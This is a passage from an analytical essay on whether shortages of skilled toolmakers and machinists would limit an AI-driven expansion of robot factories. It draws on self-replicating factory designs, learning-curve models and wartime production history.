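But 90 per cent may be too optimistic. A redesign includes making fixtures, running trial parts and adjusting the process, which an AI can't do without hands. If this work takes half of the 20,000 hours, AI can do at most the other half, and the break-even volume falls only to 1,000 units. No realistic value of *a* would make a redesign worthwhile for something a company makes only once, such as a particular mould. The novice would need AI direction to make it, or a machine would have to do the work.

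AI might also make deskilling less attractive by helping the skilled workers. If AI advice cut the skilled time per unit before any redesign (h) from 10 hours to 5, a redesign would save less time per unit, and the break-even volume in the example would rise from 200 units to 400. The expansion would still benefit, because each unit would need fewer skilled hours with or without the redesign.

Drexler gives an early example of AI-assisted design. A Chinese company told the BBC that its chess-playing robot arm would have cost around $40,000, but that using AI in engineering and manufacturing had cut this to $1,000. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of a simpler design or larger orders.

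### Robots that do the skilled work

Binder discusses robots in the fifth part of the series on the industrial explosion, and asks whether anyone would know which machines to build if an AI could do essentially any job a person can do remotely. Binder thinks they probably would, because people already operate vehicles, cranes and surgical equipment from a distance and an equally capable AI could learn to do the same.

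To find out what the machines would have to do, Binder starts with an economy that makes only what it needs for its own growth. This leaves out waiters, teachers and most other service workers. Binder then uses a US government database to divide the remaining occupations into tasks, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

| Type of task | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | more than half |
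| Operating machines such as vehicles and cranes | 6% |
| Measuring, inspecting and reading instruments | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | about 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories and 32 per cent is outdoors. The other 18 per cent is in maintenance and repair jobs, which often include installing new equipment. These jobs make up about 6 per cent of all labour.

Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but engineers have to plan every movement in advance. An AI that could see the work and decide what to do would make much of that planning unnecessary. It could also handle the occasional part that arrives in the wrong position.

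Whether robot hands are good enough is more controversial. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of each hand, and that current robots don't attempt to reproduce this sense of touch. Binder replies that people can do a lot without it. Some people with amputated arms weld and work in construction using a simple metal hook with almost no feeling. Robots are also improving quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of manipulation tasks that were beyond current systems, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers.

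The comparison with metal hooks is good evidence that a clever controller can make up for a crude hand, although people who use hooks have had years of practice. Binder also notes that demonstrations of remotely controlled robots rarely include power tools or heavy work, both common in installing a production line.

Binder concedes that robots are bad at handling things that bend, and that people still do nearly all the assembly of wire bundles for cars and machines. Robots also struggle with work done by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel, and with pushing hard in an awkward position. If companies had to automate everything today, Binder guesses that they would fail to automate a few per cent of tasks.

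Some of these tasks would disappear if engineers designed equipment for robots to install. Factories could ship whole electrical rooms ready to connect, and machines could have modules that slot into place on pins. For the remaining tasks, Binder would use people, including laid-off office workers following an AI's instructions.

The argument that people could do the remaining tasks is more convincing here than it is for toolmaking. Plugging in a cable by touch is difficult for a robot, but almost anyone can do it once they know which cable and which socket. Many of the tasks that Binder concedes still need human hands could be done by untrained people. The difficult cases are tasks that need both human hands and training, such as aligning a precision machine by feel or polishing a mould. Binder's percentages can't show how common these tasks would be in the first factories, because they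 describe a running economy, where most labour goes into production rather than setting it up.

The robots for installation and construction also don't exist yet. Binder points out that nobody has had a reason to build a general-purpose construction robot, because no controller was clever enough to operate it. Binder expects little extra delay, because designers could improve the robots during the expansion. But the first of these robots would be prototypes, so making them would require machinists at the same time as the first factories did.

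### Machines that need little tooling

A company could avoid much of the toolmaking by using machines that make many different parts. CNC machines and 3D printers need no moulds, and some machines shape sheet metal without a die by pressing a rounded tool along a programmed path. These methods are much slower than moulding or stamping.

For the first robots, this may not matter. Take the earlier example of a robot with 200 moulded parts and 500 skilled hours for each mould, and suppose that machining a part instead takes 10 minutes of a skilled person's time. The moulds use 100,000 skilled hours before the company can build a single robot. Machining uses about 33 hours per robot, so it takes fewer skilled hours in total until the company has built 3,000 robots:

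100,000 / 33.3 = 3,000

During that time the company could keep changing the design without throwing away any moulds, and toolmakers could start on the parts unlikely to change.

Flexible machines would need a lot of machine time. If each part takes two hours to machine, building 3,000 robots in a year takes 1.2 million machine hours, or 240 machines running 5,000 hours each. Some of the machined parts in Figure's prototype took more than a week, so the real number could be much higher. Machine tools are already in short supply, and gears and bearings would still need specialised grinding machines. Flexible machines therefore weaken premise 1 more for housings, brackets and other structural parts than for precision parts.

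Programming takes up much of a machinist's time when every part is different, and AI is already reducing that time. *Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn 2025) describes MSP Manufacturing, an Indiana company that makes aircraft parts. Its programmers used to need between 90 minutes and a full day for each part. The company's president, Johnny Goode, said software from the British firm CloudNC could program one of the 90-minute parts in seven minutes, and an operator then spent 15 minutes refining the result, which cut the total to 22 minutes. If the operator can do other work while the software runs, the skilled time needed falls from 90 minutes to 15.

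This is one customer's account of one kind of part, and it covers only the programming. If setting up the machine and checking the part take another 90 minutes, the skilled time falls from 180 minutes to 105, so the same people could make about 1.7 times as many different parts. That would help a lot in a shortage, but the work would still require skilled people.

CloudNC's experience also supports the worry about tacit knowledge. Theo Saville, its chief executive, told Kahn that the know-how for machining a new part exists only in operators' heads, and that almost no manufacturer records what went wrong. The company spent eight years developing the software and runs a 15-person factory in Essex partly to produce its own data. This suggests an AI company can obtain such knowledge without waiting for machinists to write it down, but may have to make many parts first. A more general AI might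 need to make fewer.

MSP cannot yet use the software to replace its machinists with novices. Goode said the company now needs only a few programmers, and it has encouraged other employees to improve their programming so that they can use CloudNC. But operators need experience producing a part on their own before MSP lets them use the software. Someone who has never programmed a part may not notice when the AI makes a mistake, and a mistake can damage an expensive machine.

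## How much skilled work is left over, and how fast it shrinks

Both sides of the debate expect people to do some of the work in the first robot factories and much less of it later. They disagree about how much skilled work will remain after robots and AI do what they can, and how quickly that remainder will shrink as more factories open. Designers of self-replicating factories calculate the remainder from closure, the share of parts, materials and work that a self-replicating system supplies for itself, so a factory with 95 per cent closure gets the other 5 per cent from outside.

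### What closure measures

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, lists three requirements for a self-replicating system. The system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can direct every process by itself. Skilled workers fill gaps in matter closure by finishing parts that no machine can finish, and gaps in information closure by working out what to do when a machine stops.

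The system has to make every kind of part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. If a robot plant's only gear grinder would need 40 years to supply a second plant, the plant can't copy itself in any useful sense. Designers usually fill a gap by adding a machine, but that machine's own parts may create more gaps.

Full closure is clearly possible at some scale, because the factories of the United States can together make more factories, but people run them. Freitas and Merkle call an economy self-replicating if it makes all of its own structure, whether people or machines control it, so their proof doesn't show that an economy could do without skilled labour. They also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars with almost no bought parts. That was nearly full closure for cars, but it doesn't mean the complex could have built another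 River Rouge.

Closure percentages also depend on what counts as a part. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. This is easy because someone else has done nearly all the work.

### What the designs needed from outside

Freitas and Gilbreath's report came out of a 1980 NASA summer study. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use local materials to grow and to build copies of itself. People on Earth would have to build the seed, but according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), it could produce a duplicate in a year.

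The team argued for replication mainly because it would reduce the labour of setting up factories. Even a highly automated factory eventually wears out, runs out of local ore or becomes obsolete, and people then have to come back and build another. A factory that could build its own successor would largely remove that need.

The argument also applies on Earth, where automation has mostly reduced the labour of running factories. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a line of six computer-controlled machine tools at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand. Three operators and a supervisor ran it, and matching its output by hand would have taken about 30 operators. The line saved nearly nine-tenths of the running labour, but engineers still had to design and install it. If the number of factories doubles every year, so does the installation work. However, standard equipment and easier programming also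 reduce that work, even if a factory can't copy itself completely.

The NASA team calculated that the factory could reach 90 per cent closure in the chemical elements it needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Getting the rest would take 10 to 1,000 times as much soil, so the team thought importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. The last few per cent of skilled work may also be much harder to automate than the rest, although this calculation concerns rare elements rather than labour.

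Designers call the imported items "vitamin parts". According to Freitas and Merkle, several studies of manufacturing in space found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable, with microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments among the likely imports. Computer chips are the standard example because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A robot factory on Earth can buy its chips, so its equivalent of a vitamin part is anything it can't buy quickly, which could include an experienced integrator's time.

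Japan's Fanuc, which makes robots and machine-tool controls, opened a plant in 1981 where robots built other robots with very few people. The plant failed commercially and eventually closed. In a new plant that opened in 1998, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots from supplied parts. But Freitas and Merkle note that engineers still had to create automated lines, developing and debugging most robotic assembly processes for a specific product. Robots could therefore assemble other robots long before they could set up the assembly line themselves.

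### Starting with a factory that can't copy itself

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with much less than a complete factory. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, small chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth build it and control the robots remotely. This equipment makes a cruder second generation, which weighs 2.5 times as much because its metals are poor. Later generations improve until the sixth makes everything it needs.

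In their model, the third generation makes 90 per cent of its electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. Rockets have to deliver 12 to 41 tonnes in total, depending on how fast the industry grows.

Electronics are only about 5 per cent of the first set's weight, so an industry that imported all of them would still have about 95 per cent closure by weight. But Metzger and colleagues find that these imports would grow exponentially with the industry, and that within a few decades the chips alone would cost too much to launch. The need for skilled labour grows in the same way. If every new factory needs people for 5 per cent of the work, 20 new factories need as much human work as one factory built entirely by people. The plan would need a growing and expensive workforce of remote operators until the robots became autonomous, and the cost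 estimate leaves these operators out.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI-run industry could gradually become less dependent on human-controlled resources as it makes a larger share of its own inputs. This is reasonable for the share of inputs that people supply, but the total amount they supply can still rise if the industry grows faster than that share falls.

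Metzger's first set makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or about 24.5 tonnes a year if it runs 70 per cent of the time. A second-generation set weighs about 19 tonnes, so making one takes nine or ten months. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) also considers a case where only 80 per cent of the parts are acceptable, in which making the set takes about a year.

The same paper requires closure separately for each class of goods, because extra steel can't make up for missing motors, electronics or measuring equipment. A robot factory's workforce similarly needs to be assessed trade by trade, because even a large surplus of assemblers can't make up for a missing toolmaker.

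### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print parts for more printers, is a useful test because people built thousands of them. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the machine made 48 per cent of its own parts, or 13 per cent counting nuts, bolts and washers. Builders bought the motors, electronics and steel rods, then assembled and adjusted the machine by hand. A commercial printer made the plastic parts for the first one.

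Even with such low closure, the number of machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months. Some of these were related machines that RepRaps had not made, and Jones and colleagues can't say how many. The number could grow this fast because everything the printer couldn't provide was easy to get. Shops sold the parts cheaply, and many hobbyists could follow the instructions. Low closure therefore slows growth only if the missing inputs are scarce.

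Copies worked as well as the original because builders could correct small errors by turning adjustment screws. But the builders needed measuring tools from outside, usually digital callipers. This problem would be harder in a robot factory, where someone has to align precision machines to much finer tolerances.

A simpler design can let a machine make more of its own parts. Some users replaced RepRap's ball bearings with plain ones, which raised the share of parts the machine could make itself from 48 to 57 per cent. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) estimated that design changes could raise this to 67 per cent, and three new printing heads to 94. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also favours simplicity over sophistication for a self-replicating lunar industry, and predicts that it would reach full material closure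 with some resources from asteroids. An AI designing the first robots could similarly avoid parts that only an expert can finish, though the robots would perform somewhat worse.

| Design | Closure claimed | Supplied from outside | Who makes the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study, 1980 | Full closure possible in principle; 90–95% may be cheaper | The seed, any vitamin parts, remote direction | People on Earth |
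| Space manufacturing studies in Freitas and Merkle's survey | 90–96% | Microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments | Existing industry |
| Metzger and colleagues | 90% of electronics in the third generation, 100% in the sixth | Complete machines at first, then electronics and chips; remote operators | People on Earth |
| RepRap | 48% of parts, or 13% with fasteners | Motors, electronics, rods, fasteners, assembly and adjustment | A commercial printer and human assemblers |

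In every case, people or existing industry make the first copy. High closure can reduce the skilled work needed in later factories, but not in a factory that has to be built before the robots exist.

### When skilled labour runs short

A simple model shows when the remaining work would start to limit growth. Suppose there are K factories, their number grows at a rate g per year, and each new one takes h years of skilled work. The skilled work needed per year is:

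gKh

Skilled labour limits growth once this exceeds the number of skilled workers available, L. That happens when the number of factories reaches:

K* = L / (gh)

Suppose each factory takes 1,500 skilled worker-years, including toolmaking and commissioning. Epoch AI's crew of about 2,000 builders would do that much work in nine months, but many of them would not be skilled tradespeople, so 1,500 may be too high unless suppliers also do a lot of skilled work.

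*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, after allowing for construction lags and more expensive mining and energy. With 20,000 skilled workers, the limit is about 22 factories at a growth rate of 0.6 a year and 14 at 0.95.

Epoch's forecast implies about 500,000 humanoids a year from each plant, so 22 plants would make 11 million a year, which is a lot for a stage when skilled labour is supposed to limit production. Beyond 22 plants, however, the 20,000 workers could add only 13 plants a year, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before and growth would no longer be exponential.

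### Adding a learning curve

The model so far assumes that the hundredth factory takes as much skilled work as the first. A learning curve describes the fall in cost or labour per unit as the total number made grows, often stated as a percentage per doubling. If h₁ is the skilled work in the first factory, the nth takes:

hₙ = h₁n⁻ᵇ

The exponent b depends on how fast people learn. If the work per factory falls by 20 per cent each time the number built doubles, b is 0.32. The second factory then takes 1,200 worker-years, the fourth 960 and the eighth 768. The first twenty factories take about 15,700 worker-years altogether, compared with 30,000 without learning.

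| Fall in skilled work per doubling | Work for the 20th factory, worker-years | Total for 20 factories, worker-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 950 | 21,900 |
| 20% | 570 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 320 | 11,100 |

These totals assume that each factory benefits from the experience of all the earlier ones, which is impossible if a company builds them at the same time. If it builds one pilot plant and then starts the other 19 together, only the pilot's experience is available to them, and the total is 24,300 worker-years. Building one, then four, then 15 lowers the total to 18,900 but takes an extra round of construction. A company in a hurry therefore loses some of the benefit of learning when skilled workers are hardest to find.

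Learning also doesn't stop the demand for skilled workers from rising. With the learning curve included, and K standing for the number of factories built so far, the skilled work needed per year is about:

gh₁K¹⁻ᵇ

When the number of factories doubles, each new one takes 20 per cent less work but the industry builds twice as many, so total demand for labour rises by 60 per cent. Demand stays level only if the work per factory halves with every doubling, and if learning is slower than that, a fixed workforce eventually becomes too small.

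However, it may take a long time for the remaining skilled work to become too small to limit growth. The table shows how many factories the industry could have before skilled labour limited growth, assuming 1,500 worker-years for the first factory and a growth rate of 0.6 a year.

| Skilled workers available | No learning | 10% per doubling | 20% per doubling | 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
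| 5,000 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 34 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 39 | 97 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 260 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

With 20,000 skilled workers and a 20 per cent learning rate, the industry could grow to 97 factories, enough to make about 48 million robots a year. Starting from one factory, it would take nearly eight years to reach that limit. With 100,000 workers, less than a third of the toolmakers and machinists in the United States, it would have about a thousand factories before running short of workers.

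The results depend heavily on how much skilled work the first factory takes. An expanding robot industry also needs gear plants, machine-tool builders and power stations, as the volume argument about grinding machines showed. If building these tripled the skilled work per robot factory, the limit with 20,000 workers and 20 per cent learning would fall from 97 to 19. With only 5,000 workers, the limit would be two or three, and the shortage would begin almost immediately. One small trade, such as people who can align gear grinders, could run short this early even if the wider pool of skilled workers was large.

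### Training and automation in the model

The workforce can also grow. If apprenticeships doubled it every four years, then with 20 per cent learning the number of factories could eventually double every 2.7 years. This is much faster than today's industry grows but less than half the speed of Binder's automated economy. To keep up with growth of 0.6 a year, the skilled workforce would have to double every 1.7 years, which would require training far quicker than an apprenticeship. AI-directed labour would meet this requirement if a novice with a headset could become useful within months.

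If robots did 90 per cent of the skilled work in every factory, the limit with 20,000 workers and 20 per cent learning would rise from 97 factories to about 2,900. Reaching the new limit would take an extra 5.7 years at the same growth rate, and automating 99 per cent would add another 5.7 years.

This is a strong reason to think that partial automation would get the expansion through its early years. Industry would have a long time to automate the last few per cent. If each factory made half a million robots a year, total output would be well over a billion a year by the time the shortage returned. But the calculation assumes that robots can do 90 per cent of the work in each trade. If they did all the assembly and wiring but none of the mould finishing, the number of mould finishers would still limit the expansion.

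In Metzger's schedule, the share of electronics that is imported falls from 10 per cent to 5, then to 1, then to zero. If the industry doubled with each generation, the amount imported would stay level once and then fall. Skilled work in the first robot factories would need a similar decline. To keep the total from growing, people would have to do at most half as much of it per factory each time the number of factories doubled.

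### How fast the work might fall

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before a product's cost halves. Converted to the fall per doubling, they are as follows:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
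| Robots | 1 | 50% |

A 20 per cent fall is therefore close to the figure for the whole economy. The rate for robots is exactly fast enough to stop demand for skilled workers from growing, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't publish its data.

These are also costs of products, which factories may make by the million, and they fall because of cheaper materials, larger plants and better designs as well as workers learning. Companies build far fewer factories, and each site has its own building, suppliers and crew. A lower rate, perhaps 10 per cent, is quite possible for the skilled part of the work.

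A smooth curve probably understates how much less work the second factory takes. Suppose that 900 of the first factory's 1,500 worker-years go to work done once per design, such as writing the control programs. The second factory then takes only 600, a fall of 60 per cent, and 20 factories take 12,900 even if nobody learns anything else. But those 600 worker-years recur at every site, so with 20,000 workers the limit would be 56 factories, compared with 97 for the smooth 20 per cent curve. Reusing the design gives a large saving at once, but any further saving has to come from improving or automating installation.

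Figure's fast ramp-up and the yields at Intel's copied plants are encouraging evidence of learning to run a factory, but they don't measure the skilled hours needed to build and commission the next one. An AI that recorded every fault at the first site could probably pass on those lessons faster than a travelling crew of integrators, but it could only learn about faults after they occurred.

### Redesigning the factory or copying it

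The learning curve assumes that each factory is a copy of the last. A major redesign makes some of the experience useless, and in the worst case the skilled work needed goes back up to 1,500 worker-years.

| Policy for 20 factories, with 20% learning | Skilled worker-years |
|---|---|
| One design throughout | 15,700 |
| One redesign, after the tenth factory | 18,900 |
| A redesign after every fifth factory | 22,400 |
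| A new design for every factory | 30,000 |

Most redesigns would be less disruptive than this. A new robot hand might leave the power supply, the conveyors and most of the special machines unchanged. If only a third of the work started again after every fifth factory, the total would be about 18,000 worker-years.

A redesign can also save skilled work, for example by replacing a part that needs hand finishing. Suppose a company has built ten factories and plans ten more, and a redesign would restart the learning curve. To break even, the new design has to cut the work in its first factory by 34 per cent. If the company plans 90 more factories, a cut of 13 per cent is enough. An early redesign also needs a smaller cut, because the company has less experience to lose. After two factories, with ten more planned, the break-even cut is 14 per cent. So the best time for a major redesign is probably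 just after the first factory or two, once their faults are known, followed by a long run of copies.

Some self-replication plans let the design change between generations. Freitas and Gilbreath didn't require the lunar factory's successors to be exact copies, because remote designers could improve them. In the plan of Metzger and colleagues, each generation from the crude second one onward makes something more advanced than itself. This suits a lunar industry that has to advance from simple machinery to chipmaking, but the builders never get much practice with one design. A better product also doesn't necessarily leave less work for people. RepRap's second version weighed half as much as the first and cost €350 in materials instead of €500, yet it still made only 48 per cent of its own parts.

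But freezing the design could slow the expansion. Forethought expects technological improvement to double the growth rate of the robot population after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. Going from one factory to 20 takes a little over four doublings, so a company that kept the same design throughout might miss a large increase in its growth rate.

But faster production helps little while the company has too few skilled workers to commission new lines. Until it has enough, or robots can do the commissioning themselves, it would do better to copy one design and test improvements at a single development plant, as Intel does. After that, it could introduce many changes at once.

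## What past emergency expansions show

In the Second World War, American manufacturers did roughly this, freezing designs and copying them, and forecasters often cite the result as proof that output can rise fast. The factories built almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945, but they started slowly. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, part of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that none of the new combat-aircraft plants the government authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. None reached full production before 1943. Until then, older plants with experienced staff expanded and built most of the aircraft.

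### The machine-tool shortage

Machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, are powered machines that cut metal. A factory needs them to make its product, and toolmakers need them to make its jigs and dies. Before the war, according to Time magazine, about 800 small family firms built them, with little or no mass production. These firms are a good historical match for the specialist machine builders that a robot expansion would depend on.

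Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, give shipments for the 1930s and for the peak of the war. The figures for 1939 to 1941 come from two magazine reports, Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* and Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*

| Period | US machine-tool output |
|---|---|
| 1929–38 | $100 million a year |
| 1939 | $200 million |
| 1940 | $450 million |
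| 1941 | $775–840 million |
| April 1942–June 1943 | $100 million a month |

Most toolmakers at first resisted pressure to expand, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Aircraft companies started placing large orders in February 1940, when Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the biggest toolmakers, had a record backlog of only $9 million. Foreign buyers were competing for the same machines, and exports had risen from the usual 20 to 25 per cent of output to nearly half, according to an early guess in Time.

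By the spring of 1941, four engine makers, including Ford and Curtiss-Wright, were behind on deliveries because they lacked machine tools. The Omaha plant of the aircraft company Martin was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had only half its tools, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history.

The government responded by deciding who got the machines. From March 1941 it restricted deliveries to civilian industry, and after Pearl Harbor it set up a pool of common tools to lease or sell to manufacturers. Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the priority system. He found that officials knew the country needed new plants but generally didn't realise the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

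Output quadrupled between 1939 and 1941, doubling about once a year. That is close to the growth rate of Binder's automated economy, and people achieved it in an industry that worked mostly by craft methods. But the industry was recovering from the Depression, so it had spare capacity, and higher prices may account for some of the increase.

The workforce grew more slowly, from 43,000 to 110,000 over the same two years, or one doubling every 18 months. Deliveries per worker rose by about 60 per cent. Some of this rise came from subcontractors, whose workers are not in the payroll figures. *1941*, a review of that year's engineering posted online in 2013, reports that firms new to machine building were entering the field, largely on contract to established builders. Munitions makers were also mostly using standard machine types and existing designs, which let builders make larger batches.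 One company, Cincinnati, produced 1,000 machine tools in four weeks.

The aircraft industry was largely tooled up by the end of 1942, although late tools delayed a few plants in 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) put the machine-tool workforce at 122,600 in January 1943, four times its level in January 1939. Order backlogs averaged four months in late August. By September, demand for machine tools had passed its peak, and many machine-tool makers were converting their plants to make munitions.

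Toolmakers never delivered as much as the government asked for. The War Production Board wanted $166 million worth of machine tools a month in 1942, but shipments averaged $100 million a month from April 1942 to June 1943. Even so, the country had a substantial surplus of machine tools by mid-1943, so the original target was probably too high.

The toolmakers had good reason to be reluctant in 1940. After the war the government sold 300,000 surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and production slumped for five years. Then the Korean War brought the shortage back. The wartime boom hadn't permanently turned machine building into mass production. According to Time's *The Key to Rearmament*, special machines took months to design and months more to make, and even standard milling machines were almost handmade.

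### Giving skilled workers the hardest tasks

Most war workers operated machines rather than building them, and manufacturers chose machines that novices could run, such as the turret lathe, which carries several cutting tools on a rotating head. A skilled worker sets the tools in advance, and an unskilled operator then uses levers and switches to move each into position in turn. An ordinary engine lathe requires much more skill from its operator.

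Ristuccia and Tooze compiled machine counts from surveys of American metalworking plants.

| Machine | January 1940 | January 1945 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine lathes | 95,000 | 140,000 | 1.5 times |
| Turret lathes | 48,000 | 102,000 | 2.1 times |
| Automatic lathes with several spindles | 19,000 | 45,000 | 2.4 times |
| Gear-cutting machines | 21,000 | 55,000 | 2.7 times |
| Centreless grinders, for round parts | 3,100 | 14,800 | 4.8 times |

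The longer the production run, the more machines one skilled worker can keep going. Suppose a turret lathe takes a skilled worker four hours to set up and then runs for 80 hours without one. Each lathe needs the worker for four hours in every 84, so one worker can keep 21 lathes going. If the run lasts only four hours, one worker can keep only two going.

Firms also reorganised the work. *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a government training bulletin, describes an expanding engine plant in Paterson, New Jersey. Its owner couldn't find enough craftsmen, so it broke skilled jobs into separate production operations and trained unskilled people to do them. In 1941 the Social Security Administration reported that plants were also training experienced workers for more highly skilled jobs. Newcomers could then take over the simpler tasks, leaving craftsmen free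 for work that nobody else could do.

Deskilling let the aircraft industry grow from about 100,000 workers in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, including suppliers. The industry had no serious trouble finding enough people overall, but skilled labour was the great difficulty, according to *The Production Record*, because new methods couldn't eliminate the need for it and a large unskilled workforce needed skilled supervisors. Deskilling therefore created some demand for skilled workers as well as reducing it. High turnover also meant more people had to be trained, since manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people in 1942 for every 1,000 they gained.

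The army was also competing for skilled workers. In May 1941 some local draft boards were still taking men with valuable industrial skills, according to *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941), a news report. Defence officials wanted the boards to defer craftsmen, and their spokesmen said one key man on an assembly line was worth many in uniform.

Deskilling went less far in the toolroom than on the production line. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Structure of the Machine-Tool Accessories Industry, January 1945* (1946) compared shops that made tools and dies to order with shops that made accessories in quantity. Workers earned an average of $1.28 an hour in the first group and $1.08 in the second, partly because the two groups employed different mixes of occupations. This fits the argument that making things in small numbers still needs skilled workers, even when they are very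 scarce.

### Training lens grinders

In August 1940 the US government set up Training Within Industry, a programme to help war contractors train their own workers. Its first problem was a shortage of precision lens grinders. *The TWI Facilitator's Guide* quotes a request for 350 qualified lens grinders to work in government arsenals and navy yards.

According to the programme's final report, as summarised in AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, the new methods cut training from the usual five years to less than four months, and by 1945 to less than six weeks. The programme reported these results itself, but even if it exaggerated them, they seriously challenge the idea that precision work always needs years of training.

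The graduates probably couldn't do everything a traditional lens grinder could. *More Production Through Training*, the programme's advice to employers, recommended training inexperienced people to their highest skill on one limited operation as quickly as possible. It also warned employers against replacing skilled workers with narrow specialists, and advised them to fill the more skilled jobs by promoting more experienced workers.

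Lens grinding was also repetitive. The government wanted hundreds of people for the same trade, and each would grind many similar lenses, so it was worth working out the best way to teach every step. A first robot factory would have some work like this, such as assembling joints, but nobody could spend weeks practising how to make a mould that the factory needs only once.

The programme later concentrated on supervisors. Its standard course took ten hours over five sessions, for groups of ten. One trainer could prepare ten supervisors in a week, and each of them could then teach a whole team. An AI that watched every worker would make even this training unnecessary, provided somebody had first worked out how to do the job.

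### Ford's Willow Run plant

Before World War II, an order for 50 planes was large. Aircraft firms made parts in small batches, and skilled mechanics put each plane together in one place, adjusting the parts as they went. At Willow Run, near Detroit, Ford tried to build the four-engined B-24 bomber the way it built cars.

Ford's engineers split the plane into 11 major assemblies and then into 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. They replaced some riveted parts with castings. Their most controversial decision was to shape the aluminium with hard steel dies instead of the usual soft metal dies. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that the steel dies were more precise and lasted longer. But hard steel is more difficult to cut, so a die takes more work to make and alter.

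In August 1940 the War Department let aircraft manufacturers buy jigs, dies, fixtures, materials and other production equipment before signing contracts. Across the industry, these items together cost more than constructing the new plants.

Ford could still justify so much tooling because it spread the work over thousands of planes. Suppose Willow Run needed 20,000 dies and fixtures, each taking 200 skilled hours, or 4 million hours. Ford built 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits for other plants to assemble, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Over all 8,685, the tooling would come to about 460 hours per plane. By comparison, Consolidated, which designed the B-24, needed 14,500 hours to build one in San Diego in January 1944. If the war had ended after Ford built 100 planes, the tooling would have come to 40,000 hours per plane.

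Construction began in March 1941. The first plan was for 100 kits a month, but the government soon raised it to 150 kits and 200 finished planes. Ford started production later than most other aircraft manufacturers. It had trouble adapting car methods to aircraft, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. In December 1942 the plants in Tulsa and Fort Worth, which the government had built to assemble Ford's kits, were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less.

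By April 1944 Willow Run was completing a bomber every 63 minutes, fast enough to make the planned 350 a month with two eight-hour shifts, six days a week. Reaching that rate had taken about three years from the start of construction. Ford was one of the most experienced mass producers in the world, and the B-24 was already in production elsewhere, so the delay is a reason to doubt that a car company could switch to humanoids in six months.

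The B-24 needed constant design changes, which made it harder to build on an assembly line, according to The Henry Ford's *Overhead View of Tool and Die Department, Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Crews in different theatres of war wanted different armour, guns, fuel tanks and radios. The air forces couldn't hold up production for every change, so they sent finished planes to modification centres, where mechanics altered them.

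Freezing the basic aircraft design kept production lines running, but it shifted some of the skilled work to separate modification centres. A heavy bomber could need hundreds of hours of extra work. The first centre opened in January 1942, and there were eventually 28, employing more than 45,000 people at their peak. At first, the air forces relied mainly on airlines for this work, because the airlines already had maintenance shops and the aircraft companies were too busy.

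The centres employed only about 2 per cent as many people as the aircraft industry, so the compromise was probably worthwhile. Robot makers might need fewer such centres because they could make many changes in software, but robots with faulty gearboxes or weak fingers would still have to go back to a workshop.

### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine's manufacturers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera, avoided most of this delay. They started in workshops without conventional factory infrastructure and increased output to more than 2 million drones a year, according to Denain and Rivière.

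This was possible because the drone has few parts, and workshops can buy most of them ready-made, including the motors, propellers, cameras, batteries and circuit boards. Other manufacturers were already making these for hobby drones and consumer electronics, so they had already paid for the moulds and special machines. A machine can cut the frame from flat sheet, and a worker can put the drone together with screws and a soldering iron.

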